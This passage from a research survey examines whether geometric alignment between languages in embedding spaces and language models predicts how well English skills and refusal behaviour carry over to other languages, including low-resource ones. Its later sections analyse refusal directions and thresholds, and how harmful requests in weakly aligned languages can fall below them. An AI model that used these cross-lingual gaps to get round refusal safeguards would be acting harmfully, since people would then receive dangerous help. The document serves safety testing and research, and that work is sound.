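Part of the disagreement comes from the mapping method. The 2018 failures came from the method without a dictionary, while the 2020 study used dictionaries of 1,000 or 5,000 word pairs. Søgaard and colleagues' makeshift dictionary of identically spelled words, which had helped with Finnish, also raised precision from about zero to 31.5% for Estonian and 43.0% for Greek, but only from 81.9% to 82.6% for Spanish. Moderate differences in shape only lowered accuracy when there was a dictionary, but could cause complete failure without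 one because the search never found a starting point.

Eger, Hoenen and Mehler (2016), in *Language classification from bilingual word embedding graphs*, found that how important language distance appears depends on how the shared space is built. They placed English in a shared space with each of 20 other European languages and tested how well the English vectors matched human ratings of word similarity. When they trained both languages together, the results depended strongly on the second language. On one set of ratings, the correlation was 0.60 with Italian and 0.47 with Estonian. When they trained the languages separately and mapped them afterwards, it stayed between 0.56 and 0.59. Language models are closer to the first method because they also learn all their languages together, though usually without translated sentences.

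Language distance still has some effect when the amount of text is equal. Eger and colleagues used equal amounts for all 21 languages and still found groups that mostly followed language families. But the differences in meaning they measured correlated more strongly with geography (0.40) than with grammar (0.23). Finnish, for example, was relatively close to Swedish, an unrelated language. Neighbouring peoples borrow words from each other, and their encyclopaedias probably cover many of the same places and events, so the measured distances may partly reflect subject matter. With more text and only the ten largest languages, the two correlations were nearly equal, at 0.65 and 0.62.

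In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on English and one of 15 other languages, with the same amount of text for each. They counted how often a model chose an ungrammatical English sentence over a grammatical one where an English-only model had chosen correctly. When a model learned both languages from the start, syntactically distant languages caused somewhat more of these errors, but the correlation of 0.37 could be due to chance. When it learned only the other language for the first three quarters of training, the correlation rose to 0.74. So grammatical distance matters even when both languages have the same amount of data, and it matters more when one language is dominant. The dominant language in commercial models is usually English, which was the weaker one here, so the size of the effect may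 not carry over.

Even for a fixed pair of languages, training can change how well the spaces match. In *IsoVec*, Marchisio and colleagues trained word vectors with an added penalty for differing in shape from the English space. The best version raised translation accuracy from 15.2% to 16.9% for Bengali and from 14.4% to 17.1% for Ukrainian, but only from 11.6% to 11.8% for Tamil. The training text was the same, a million lines of news or fewer, and the small gains suggest that a penalty on shape can't make up for missing text.

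### The same languages with different subjects

A word's vector depends on the words around it, and these change with the subject. In parliamentary debates "treatment" may often appear near "equal" and "fair", and in medical documents near "dose" and "patient". Two collections of text in the same language can therefore produce different spaces.

Søgaard and colleagues tested the effect of subject matter using parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia articles and medical documents in English, Spanish, Finnish and Hungarian. They cut every collection to 1.1 million sentences and mapped each English collection to each collection in the other languages without a dictionary. English and Spanish aligned well whenever both collections came from the same domain. When one was parliamentary and the other was medical or from Wikipedia, precision was close to zero, even though the languages, script, algorithm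 and amount of text were the same. Finnish and Hungarian aligned poorly with English in every combination.

Cutting the text to 1.1 million sentences had alone lowered the score for Spanish from about 81% to 46.5%, even with Wikipedia on both sides. The difference in subject matter therefore lowered the score more than losing most of the text did. But with identically spelled words as a dictionary, many of the mismatched combinations gave decent results, so the spaces still shared much of their structure.

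In *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?*, Marchisio, Duh and Koehn (2020) found the same collapse in complete translation systems that start from such a mapping. They trained French–English and Russian–English systems on United Nations documents, using one half of the collection for French or Russian and the other half for English, so that no sentence appeared in both languages. These systems scored in the twenties on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely output matches human translations. Replacing the English half with general web pages cut the score to 3.9 for French and 0.7 for Russian, although the English text shrank by only about a tenth or less. The two halves of the UN collection shared 54% of their frequent English words, compared with 26% for the UN and web collections.

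In Vulić and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, matching the topics hardly changed the results. The experiment used a dictionary, and two Wikipedias differ less in subject matter than parliamentary proceedings and medical documents do. The mismatch may be larger for real low-resource languages, because their Wikipedias can depend on a handful of contributors with particular interests, and software has written most of the articles in a few, such as Cebuano and Waray. *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?* (Kim, Graça and Ney, 2020) also reports that dissimilar languages and mismatched domains each severely damage unsupervised translation, and that both are common in low-resource pairs.

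None of these experiments used a model that shares its weights across languages. Sharing weights should make a complete collapse less likely, because the languages don't start from unrelated axes. But it can't make up for contexts missing from the training text. If a language's training text is mostly news and scripture, its words for drugs or weapons will appear in fewer contexts than the English words do, and in different ones, and those words are common in harmful requests.

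### Separating script from language

Script has little effect on word vectors trained separately for each language. If every Cyrillic letter in a Russian corpus were replaced with its own Latin letter or combination, each word would still appear beside the same words, so the space would look much the same. Script matters in a language model because all languages draw on one vocabulary of tokens. English shares many tokens with Spanish, including whole words such as "hotel", but far fewer with Amharic, which uses a different script. Each shared token starts with the same vector in both languages.

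In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of shared tokens by training 24 small models, four for each of six language pairs. The four models for each pair were trained on the same text, split in the same way, and differed only in which tokens the two languages shared. The researchers varied this by giving some of the second language's tokens new ID numbers. They then trained each model, in English only, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it in the other language. Random guessing would be correct about 33% of the time.

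| Second language | All overlapping tokens shared | Only those with similar meanings | Only those with different meanings | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| German | 69.4% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 35.0% |
| Turkish | 49.5% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| Chinese | 63.3% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 36.4% |
| Arabic | 61.3% | 61.1% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| Swahili | 48.2% | 49.3% | 43.5% | 33.8% |

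Without shared tokens, even Spanish lost most of its advantage. In the middle layers of models that shared all overlapping tokens, tokens with similar meanings in both languages had more similar vectors than tokens with different meanings, by 1.3 to 5.1 standard deviations. The difference fell to between 0.5 and 1.0 in models that shared none. Languages with different scripts can still have tokens in common. Chinese and Arabic texts contain English words, and these often linked the languages. Both Chinese and Arabic did better than Turkish and Swahili, which use the Latin alphabet, so script alone does not determine how well a language does.

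Shared tokens can also make the geometry misleading. For the four languages more distant from English, when the only tokens shared with English were ones with different meanings, those tokens had more similar vectors than tokens with the same meaning but separate IDs. A high cosine similarity between single tokens may therefore reflect spelling more than meaning, which is a reason to measure whole sentences instead.

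Transliteration, which rewrites text in another script, tests the effect of script more directly. In *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained 16 models on text in its original script, in Latin letters, in phonetic symbols or in a cipher. The cipher shifted the Latin letters by a different number of places in each language, so the languages shared an alphabet but no longer shared recognisable words. On languages not seen in training, Latin letters gave the best results in 11 of 12 comparisons. For example, for models trained on related languages that all use the Latin script, accuracy in labelling parts of speech rose from 77.6% to 88.5% with Latin letters and to 88.0% with the cipher.

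Most of that gain thus came from recognising the characters at all. These tokenizers replaced characters they had never seen with a single "unknown" marker, which erased the content. The gains were small or absent for languages that had been in the training text. A current model that splits unfamiliar characters into bytes keeps them, so it would probably gain less.

In their study of 15 languages, Issam and colleagues also retrained seven models, including those for Russian, Hindi and Japanese, after converting the non-English text to Latin letters, which kept the languages and content the same. Then they showed the models each English sentence after its translation. The translation corrected significantly more grammatical errors in Latin letters than in the original script. It also introduced more new errors, but with only seven languages that increase was not statistically significant.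 A difference in script seems to limit the helpful influence of one language on another, and possibly the harmful influence too.

Results are less consistent for the kinds of models people use. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) examined Llama and Gemma models with one to nine billion parameters. They identified the units that respond mainly to one language. For Hindi and the other languages with non-Latin scripts, they compared the units for text in its own script with those for the same sentences in Latin letters. The overlap (units in both sets as a share of all units in either) was typically below 0.3. Overlap between the romanised text and English was close to zero, so writing these languages in Latin letters did not move them towards English.

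Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. The Gemma models' tokenizer gives the two versions of a sentence no tokens in common, yet the features they activated had an overlap of 0.58, against 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Rephrasing a sentence within one script changed the features slightly more (an overlap of 0.54) than changing the script did. The overlap between scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, while the overlap between unrelated sentences fell.

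The two studies counted different things. Verma and colleagues selected language-specific units, which are the least likely to be shared, whereas Karne counted every feature active at the end of the sentence, including those for its meaning. The languages also differ. Serbian is common in both scripts, so a model can learn each from plenty of text, but few people write Hindi in the systematic transliteration that Verma and colleagues used. They argue that a lack of knowledge can't be the reason, because the larger models translate romanised text quite well. However, a model may translate a form of writing adequately and still have seen much less of it. Karne's sample was also small, at 30 sentences. The most likely interpretation is that models can represent meaning independently of script if they have seen enough text in each script.

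Training a model explicitly to connect languages can help make up for a difference in script. In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025), older models answered factual questions more consistently across languages after transliteration. Versions also trained on aligned words or on text mixing several languages did about equally well in either script.

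### Causes that go together

These experiments show that each cause can make embedding spaces diverge when the others stay fixed, but not how much each contributes for a real language, because real languages rarely differ in only one way. Issam and colleagues chose their 15 languages to include a good mix of scripts, but six of the eight closest to English in syntax use the Latin alphabet, compared with two of the seven most distant. All 15 have plenty of text. Adding low-resource languages would make the causes more correlated, because many of those languages are also unrelated to English and use a different script.

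The causes also influence one another. According to *Scripts Through Time* (2026), a survey of transliteration, most language models have little or no training text in many non-Latin scripts. Their tokenizers therefore split words in those scripts into more pieces, and the models learn less from each sentence. Script and data are both necessary for the resulting distortion, and the share that a statistical model assigns to each depends on which other variables the model includes.

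*Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) tested whether further training in Arabic helped languages with similar scripts more than others. Once it controlled for the model's initial score in each language, script similarity explained almost nothing, and Hebrew gained no special advantage. This is good evidence that a similar type of script does not help during further training, although Hebrew and Arabic use different characters and share few tokens. But if unfamiliar scripts had already lowered the model's initial scores, controlling for those scores would also remove that effect from the results.

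Languages written in two scripts offer the best natural test of how script affects transfer, because grammar and vocabulary stay the same. *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) tested topic classification on a dataset with eight such languages. Apart from Mandarin, classifiers were right 61% to 76% of the time when the training and test sentences used the same script, and only 8% to 26% when the scripts differed. Accuracy across scripts still did not exceed 46% when the classifiers were built on an older multilingual language model. These comparisons may not isolate the effect of script in a large language model, because one of the two scripts usually has much more text online. Serbian is an exception, and changing the script made the least difference for Serbian.

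## How well geometry predicts the transfer of ordinary language skills

Researchers compared embedding geometry with performance in translation, grammar and reading comprehension before anyone used it to predict refusals. These tasks have right answers, and scores exist for many languages. The published correlations are often high, but most show how well a geometric measure fits known results, which is easier than predicting results for a new language.

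### Eight language pairs

Across eight language pairs, Søgaard and colleagues found an absolute correlation of 0.89 between their eigenvector similarity and the accuracy of the mapping method that needs no dictionary. The graphs were most similar for English and Spanish, where the method worked best, and least similar for English and Finnish, where it failed.

Eight pairs are too few for a precise estimate. Fisher's method shows how imprecise it is, by first converting the correlation r to a scale on which sampling error is roughly normal:

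z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For r = 0.89, Fisher's z is 1.42. Its standard error is 1/√(n − 3), or 0.447 for n = 8, so the 95% interval for z is 1.42 ± 1.96 × 0.447, or 0.55 to 2.30. This corresponds to correlations from about 0.50 to 0.98. Graph similarity would account for a quarter of the variation in accuracy at the lower limit and nearly all of it at the upper limit.

The real uncertainty is probably larger. Fisher's method assumes independent observations, but seven of the eight pairs include English. The near-zero results for Estonian, Finnish and Greek also depended partly on the random starting values. When identically spelled words serve as the dictionary, the correlation between the same similarity scores and the accuracies for the same eight pairs falls to about 0.69, and its confidence interval just includes zero. Eigenvector similarity may therefore have mainly predicted whether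 the search for a map would fail.

### Hundreds of language pairs

Dubossarsky and colleagues tested the measures on a much larger set of lexicon induction results, covering 556 language pairs. Of these pairs, 420 had dictionaries from the translation database PanLex, 108 from the MUSE collection, and 28 from Google Translate. The researchers computed each geometric measure from word vectors trained on Wikipedia with identical settings.

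The researchers also used published results for three other tasks. The translation results covered translation from 54 languages into English. The parsing results came from programs trained to analyse sentence structure in one of 31 languages and then tested on another. Part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, supplied another 840 language pairs. For comparison, they took three linguistic distances from the URIEL database: typological distance (differences in syntax), distance on the family tree of languages, and geographic distance.

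The table gives the size of each correlation with performance. The lexicon columns are for the Procrustes method.

| Measure | PanLex (420 pairs) | MUSE (108) | Google Translate (28) | Translation (54) | Parsing (930) | Tagging (840) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular value gap | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Effective condition number | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
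| Eigenvector similarity | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Gromov–Hausdorff distance | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Typological distance | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Family-tree distance | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Geographic distance | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Best combination | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.59 |

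On the PanLex pairs, the singular value gap correlated with accuracy at 0.74 to 0.76, depending on the mapping method. Eigenvector similarity correlated at only 0.49 to 0.53, far below the 0.89 found earlier on eight pairs. The eigenvector results are not strictly comparable, because Dubossarsky and colleagues used much larger graphs, of 10,000 words. But a tester who had relied on the earlier result would have expected much better predictions than the measure gave on 420 pairs.

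In machine translation, typological distance predicted transfer better than any geometric measure, at 0.66 against 0.56 for the singular value gap. This may be because a translation system has to get word order right, and word vectors carry little information about it. With only 54 languages, the difference could also be due to chance. Typological distance also did slightly better in one of the lexicon comparisons, at 0.64 against 0.60, which used a more elaborate mapping method on the MUSE pairs.

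The 420 PanLex pairs are not independent. They come from two groups of 15 languages, and each pair counts twice, once in each direction, although the singular value gap is the same both ways. If the pairs were independent, Fisher's method would give a correlation of 0.74 a 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.78, so the true uncertainty is wider than that. The correlations also do not separate the effect of geometry from that of the amount of text, since a small Wikipedia could cause both a large singular value gap and poor translations. Dubossarsky and colleagues left the effect of training data to future work.

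### Why a good fit overstates prediction

The last row of the table comes from stepwise regression, which predicts performance as a weighted sum of several distances. It adds a distance only if doing so significantly improves the fit given those already included, here at the 1% level. This prevents two distances with nearly the same information from both counting. On the PanLex pairs, the procedure kept the singular value gap, the effective condition number and all three linguistic distances. Together they correlated with accuracy at 0.91 and so accounted for 83% of its variation, compared with 55% for the singular value gap alone. Geometry and linguistic distance therefore seem to carry partly different information.

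But this is an in-sample result, because the same pairs were used to choose the distances, weight them and measure the fit. Some of that fit is always due to chance. Across n independent observations, p predictors unrelated to the outcome still explain p/(n − 1) of its variation on average. For three such predictors and 28 pairs, that is 3/27, or 11%, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.33. Choosing the best three of eight candidates inflates the fit further. The smallest set, with 28 pairs, had the highest combined correlation, at 0.93 with one of the mapping methods.

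For five predictors and 420 pairs, the same formula gives only about 1%, but it assumes that the pairs are independent, and many of them share a language. Thai, for example, is in 28 of them. If Thai is hard to map for a reason that none of the distances captures, fitting can adjust the weights to compensate, which improves the fit for all 28 pairs. The weights can't be adjusted this way for a language outside the sample.

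A held-out test avoids this problem. It removes every pair that includes Thai, repeats the whole procedure on the remaining pairs, including the choice of distances and settings, and predicts the Thai results. It then does the same for each of the other languages. Dubossarsky and colleagues, for example, used only the first 40 singular values for lexicon induction because this raised the correlations by about 10%. A held-out test would have to choose the number of singular values again for each language it leaves out.

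### Alignment with English in language models

In a language model, researchers can compare the hidden states of an English sentence and its translation directly, without fitting a map. The best-known score of this kind comes from Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*. They take n English sentences and their translations and compute cᵢⱼ, the cosine between sentence i in one language and sentence j in the other. The score is the share of sentences that are closer to their own translation than to any other sentence, in both directions:

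μ = (1/n) Σᵢ 1( cᵢᵢ > max_{j≠i} {cᵢⱼ, cⱼᵢ} )

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose that three sentences have these cosines:

| | English 1 | English 2 | English 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Swahili 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Swahili 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The first and third sentences match, but the second Swahili sentence is closer to the first English sentence than to its own translation, so the score is 2/3. Each sentence's vector is an average of its hidden states, weighted towards later tokens. The researchers compute the score at each layer and average the results. A hundred sentences are enough, since random vectors would reach a score of 0.05 less than once in 5,000 tries.

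Kargaran and colleagues applied the score to nine models, mostly with about seven billion parameters, and compared it with the models' results on three multiple-choice tests. With sentences from FLORES-200, a set of checked translations, the average correlation across languages was 0.90 for reading comprehension in 116 languages, 0.95 for general knowledge in 33, and 0.94 for science questions in 31. With Bible verses, the correlations were 0.85, 0.88, and 0.90.

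Average cosines between translations predicted performance less well than the MEXA score did. For Gemma 1, their correlation with reading comprehension was 0.77, compared with 0.93 for MEXA. Hidden states tend to point in similar directions whatever the text means, so even unrelated sentences can have a high cosine. This may help to explain why *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), which used cosines, found that their correlation with performance varied by dataset, layer and model and was sometimes not significant.

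A correlation of 0.90 also leaves room for sizeable errors. The standard deviation of the errors around a fitted line is √(1 − 0.90²), or about 44%, of the standard deviation of the scores. If a model's scores had a standard deviation of 15 points across languages, the typical error would be about 6.5 points. When a sample ranges from French to languages that a model handles very poorly, much of the correlation comes from the difference between these extremes.

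Later studies varied the score and the task. In *From Neurons to Semantics*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) based their score on which of a model's neurons are active instead of on its hidden states. The score correlated at 0.96 with benchmark results and at 0.85 with transfer, which they measured partly by training a model on a task in one language and testing it in others. That is closer to what happens with refusal training than a general benchmark is. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) gave models solved examples in one language and a question in another. Alignment between the two languages correlated with success much more strongly than linguistic similarity did, though the correlation varied by task and model.

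Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough comparison in *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*. They tested 27 versions of the alignment score on six models and 44 languages. The best version for each model had a correlation with performance of 0.68 to 0.97 for sorting texts by topic and 0.70 to 0.97 for reading comprehension. These figures somewhat overstate how well the score would predict performance for a new model, because the best version differed between models and a tester would not know which to use.

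For translation, Al Ali and colleagues also applied the version and weights that had worked best on FLORES-200, unchanged, to translations from another collection. The correlation fell for all six models, by 0.02 to 0.10. The drop is modest, but the languages were the same, so this check does not show how well the scores would predict performance in a new language.

In five of the six models, the source language's alignment with English predicted translation quality better than its alignment with the target language did. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) similarly finds that translation scores between 18 languages depend on the model's ability in each language separately, with no significant effect of the particular pairing. Lexicon induction depends on how well two separately trained spaces match, whereas a language model may need only a good representation of each language. In Al Ali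 and colleagues' results, seven closely related pairs were an exception, and direct alignment mattered most for them.

### Separating alignment from the amount of text

None of the correlations reported for MEXA and its successors adjusts for the amount of training text in each language, which strongly affects alignment. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models each trained on 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 megabytes of text in a single language. Models trained on more text had more similar representations of translated sentences, even though they shared no weights. More text also improves reading comprehension, so differences in the amount of text could produce these correlations by themselves.

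One way to rule out this explanation is to compare questions within one language, where the amount of text is the same for all of them. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025) took questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English and compared those it also answered correctly in another language with those it got wrong. One of their three measures is whether each answer option, read together with the question, is closer to its own translation than to the translation of another option.

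Alignment was higher for correctly answered questions in 30 of 33 comparisons, but the difference, which ranged from −0.8 to 14.4 percentage points, was significant in only eight. Alignment therefore has some connection with success that the amount of text can't explain, but it is much weaker than the correlations across languages suggest. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that in high-resource languages such as German, the hidden states were almost as close to English when the answer was wrong as when it was right. In Thai, they were closer to English when the answer was right.

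Ravisankar and colleagues also tested for a causal effect. While the model processed an Italian question it had previously answered incorrectly, they replaced a hidden state with the one from the English version. At one middle layer, this corrected 69% of 148 errors. Hidden states from an unrelated English question with the same answer letter also corrected some errors, but 41% changed only with the matching question. The later layers can therefore use English hidden states to answer an Italian question. However, the English state may already contain part of the answer, so the experiment does not show that better alignment alone would have helped.

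von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, changed alignment while keeping the languages and the number of training tokens fixed. They trained 39 models with a billion parameters each, on one language or on English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Only the tokenizer varied. All tokenizers had 64,000 tokens, but one divided them among 419 languages and the others among 20, five or two, which left more tokens for each language.

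With fewer languages in the tokenizer, MEXA scores rose substantially in the first half of the layers. To measure transfer, the researchers compared a model trained on, say, French and English with one trained only on the same amount of French:

transfer = (L_mono − L_bi) / L_mono

Here L is the model's error in predicting French text, so positive transfer means that learning English helped. Averaged over the four languages, transfer was between −0.2% and −0.7% with every tokenizer, and the differences were not significant. Yet the tokenizers with fewer languages made the models better at predicting text in every language. Alignment would have correctly indicated which models were better at French, but their advantage did not come from gaining more from English.

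The experiment is limited because the models were small, each configuration was trained once, and alignment in the later layers was high with every tokenizer, which left little room for improvement where it may matter most. Transfer in predicting text may also differ from transfer of a trained skill. But *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for encoders, models that represent a whole text at once instead of continuing it. Training encoders for alignment made their representations of translations more similar but did not reliably improve the models' performance on other tasks.

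### Predicting a language outside the sample

The clearest held-out test uses no hidden states. For *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) gave models the same school mathematics problems in 15 languages. They used a regression to predict accuracy from a language's number of pages in Common Crawl, its grammatical distance from English and how finely the tokenizer splits its words, along with the model's size and whether it reasoned before answering. They left out one language at a time, refitted the regression on the rest and predicted the results for the omitted language.

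Predictions made without looking inside the model missed a language's average accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, with a correlation of 0.93. For a single model in a single language, the error was 6.0 points and the correlation was 0.96, although that correlation also reflects differences in size between models. The average error for a language was 63% lower than that of a simple baseline that used averages. The number of web pages had about three times the effect of grammatical distance. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison with MEXA, and few of the 15 languages have very little text. Still, the predictions reached a correlation above 0.9 across languages without using geometry, so a similar correlation for an alignment score is weak evidence that geometry adds anything.

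Geometry could add more where these predictors fail. The language features accounted for 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the variation in how particular models did in particular languages. Several large models, for example, did much worse in Estonian than predicted. The number of Estonian web pages can't explain why some models had more trouble than others, because it is the same for all of them. Hidden states differ from model to model, so they might. Adding an alignment score to the regression and again leaving out one language at a time would show how much the score helps. The score would also need to be compared with a small amount of ordinary testing. With results from ten problem templates in the new language, Enevoldsen and colleagues reduced the prediction error for a particular model from 6.0 to 4.2 points.

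## The argument from similar spaces to shared safety behaviour

A geometric measure could predict reading comprehension well but refusal badly, because answering a reading question correctly depends on many details of the text, while refusing a request depends mainly on how harmful the request is. The argument that such a measure should predict refusal has four premises, all of which must be true.

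Stating the premises takes two definitions. At a given layer, the refusal direction r is the average hidden state of harmful English requests minus the average hidden state of harmless ones. The harmfulness score of a request x is the projection of its hidden state h(x) onto that direction:

s(x) = r · h(x) / ‖r‖

In a simplified picture of the decision, the model refuses when s(x) is above a fixed number, the refusal threshold.

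### Four premises

For English and Swahili, the argument runs as follows:

1. If the two languages' spaces match, a request and its Swahili translation occupy corresponding places.
2. Harmful requests therefore stand apart from harmless ones in Swahili as cleanly as they do in English.
3. The direction the model uses for refusal in English points the same way in Swahili, from harmless requests to harmful ones.
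4. Harmful requests in Swahili score high enough along that direction to exceed the refusal threshold.

Each premise can be false even if all the earlier ones are true. Translations of a request for a drug recipe, for example, may not correspond even when alignment scores are high, because most of these scores are based on encyclopaedic sentences and Bible verses, which include hardly any such requests. Many older measures also ignore which word translates which.

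Even if translations do correspond, the match is only approximate, and the error may be larger than the distance between a harmful request and a harmless one that resembles it. For example, "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?" may lie close together in English but overlap in Swahili. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on English separated such pairs much less well in low-resource languages.

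Harmful requests in another language may also be cleanly separated from harmless ones, but along a different direction than in English. Later layers trained to produce refusals in English would then not respond to that separation. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that refusal directions taken from languages with very weak safety behaviour do not reliably control refusal in other languages.

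Finally, the direction may be right but the scores along it too low to trigger a refusal. Aziz and colleagues found that the refusal rate fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones, even though harmful and harmless requests were still well separated in the hidden states in most languages.

Even if all four premises are true, the argument only shows that refusals carry over where spaces match. It does not show that refusals fail where spaces do not match, which is what a tester looking for failures needs to know. Refusals may still work there because the model had safety training in the second language itself, or because it turns down requests that it barely understands. A poor match is therefore only a reason to test whether refusals fail in that language.

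### From separate spaces to one model

Separately trained word vectors only have to match after a rotation. Each layer of a language model works on the hidden state as it is, with no rotation to align languages, so an English request and its translation have to match directly for safety behaviour to transfer.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* shows how much this matters. The researchers took models that had each learned a single language and looked for each sentence's translation among the hidden states of another model. Without a rotation they found 0.2% of the translations, and with a Procrustes rotation 88.7%. A popular similarity score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), was 0.713 in both cases. For two matrices X and Y with translations in matching rows and columns that average zero, it is

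CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

It ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating either space leaves it unchanged.

The researchers then tested whether one model could use another's hidden states. While a model completed a sentence about one country's capital, they replaced its hidden states for the country's name with the English model's hidden states for a different country. With the rotation, the second country's capital became more likely in 66% to 85% of cases, depending on the language. Without it, the rate fell below the 50% expected by chance. Even if two spaces have much the same shape, hidden states from one may therefore not work in the other unless they are rotated first.

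Sharing weights makes a direct match much more likely. In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) trained small encoders on English and one other language, then taught them in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the languages shared all eight layers, accuracy was 73.6% in French and 68.3% in Chinese. When each language had its own token vectors and its own first six layers, accuracy fell to 51.6% in French and 34.4% in Chinese. Guessing would give about 33%. Removing shared tokens alone lowered accuracy by about one point, far less than Kallini and colleagues later found on a similar task. The difference may come from the type of model, since Wu and colleagues used encoders.

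Shared weights do not make the hidden states of translations identical, because each language adds an offset of its own. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020) treats a sentence's vector as the sum of a part for its meaning and a part for its language:

h(x) = m(x) + o

The offset o is roughly the same for every sentence in a language, so one can estimate it by averaging many sentences and then subtract it. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, did this for 88 languages in one encoder. After the subtraction, the languages' spaces in the middle and later layers differed about as much as a space and a copy of it rotated by less than five degrees. The offset also affects what the model predicts. When the researchers moved hidden states to another language's average and kept only that language's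 main directions, the share of predicted tokens in that language rose from 10% to 47%.

For refusal, the offset adds a constant to every score in a language:

s(x) = r · m(x) / ‖r‖ + r · o / ‖r‖

If the last term is lower in Swahili than in English, all Swahili requests score lower by the same amount. Harmful requests still differ from harmless ones in the same direction, but they may no longer reach the threshold. CKA and most of the word-vector measures first subtract each language's average, which removes this term.

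### A near-perfect match that misses refusal

A small example shows how little an overall match can reveal about refusal. Let each hidden state have three entries, two for the subject of the request and one for its harmfulness. In English, the states are:

- a bomb design: (10, 0, 1)
- a computer virus: (−10, 0, 1)
- a soup recipe: (0, 10, −1)
- a poem: (0, −10, −1)

The harmful requests average (0, 0, 1) and the harmless ones (0, 0, −1), so r = (0, 0, 2) and the harmfulness score is the third entry. With a threshold of 0, the model refuses the requests about the bomb and the virus and answers the other two.

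In the second language, only the third entry changes. The table shows four versions of that language. The MEXA score is the share of requests whose closest match is their own translation.

| Version | Third entry, harmful / harmless | Average cosine with English | MEXA score | CKA | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as English | 1 / −1 | 1.000 | 1 | 1.0000 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
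| Flattened | 0 / 0 | 0.995 | 1 | 0.9999 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Reversed | −1 / 1 | 0.980 | 1 | 1.0000 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Lowered | −0.5 / −2.5 | 0.989 | 1 | 1.0000 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Every version matches English almost perfectly, but only the exact copy refuses any harmful requests. Flattening removes the separation between harmful and harmless requests, reversing flips the refusal direction, and lowering preserves the separation and the direction but puts every score below the threshold.

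CKA barely changes because it weights each direction by the square of its variance. In English, the squared entries add up to 200 for each subject axis and 4 for the harmfulness axis. Harmfulness therefore accounts for 1% of the variation but only 16 / 80,016, or 0.02%, of the weight in CKA.

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proves a more general version of this point. Suppose we label a set of inputs and, in each space, find the weighted sum of entries that best predicts the labels. CKA is the agreement between the two sets of predictions, averaged over all kinds of labels and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the flattened language the average is 0.9999, but the agreement for the label "harmful" is zero. Reversing an axis does not change CKA because each space gets its own best weights. A language model,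 however, has only one set of later layers for all languages.

The problem also arises with real data. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random numbers and adjusted them to make them as similar as possible to recordings from monkeys' brains. In one dataset, CKA came close to 1 even though the artificial data still carried less information than the recordings about whether the animal was attending to colour or motion. A score based on the Procrustes rotation picked up directions with little variance much earlier than CKA did.

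How far this applies to refusal depends on how many directions refusal involves. Wang and Miehling (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that changing hidden states along a single direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training. Several directions worked about equally well, and for refusals in general contexts even five dimensions were not enough. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the directions for 11 categories of refusal and found typical cosines of only 0.4 to 0.6 between them. Refusal of harmful requests seems to depend on a few directions among thousands, so a single English direction may describe some kinds of harm better than others.

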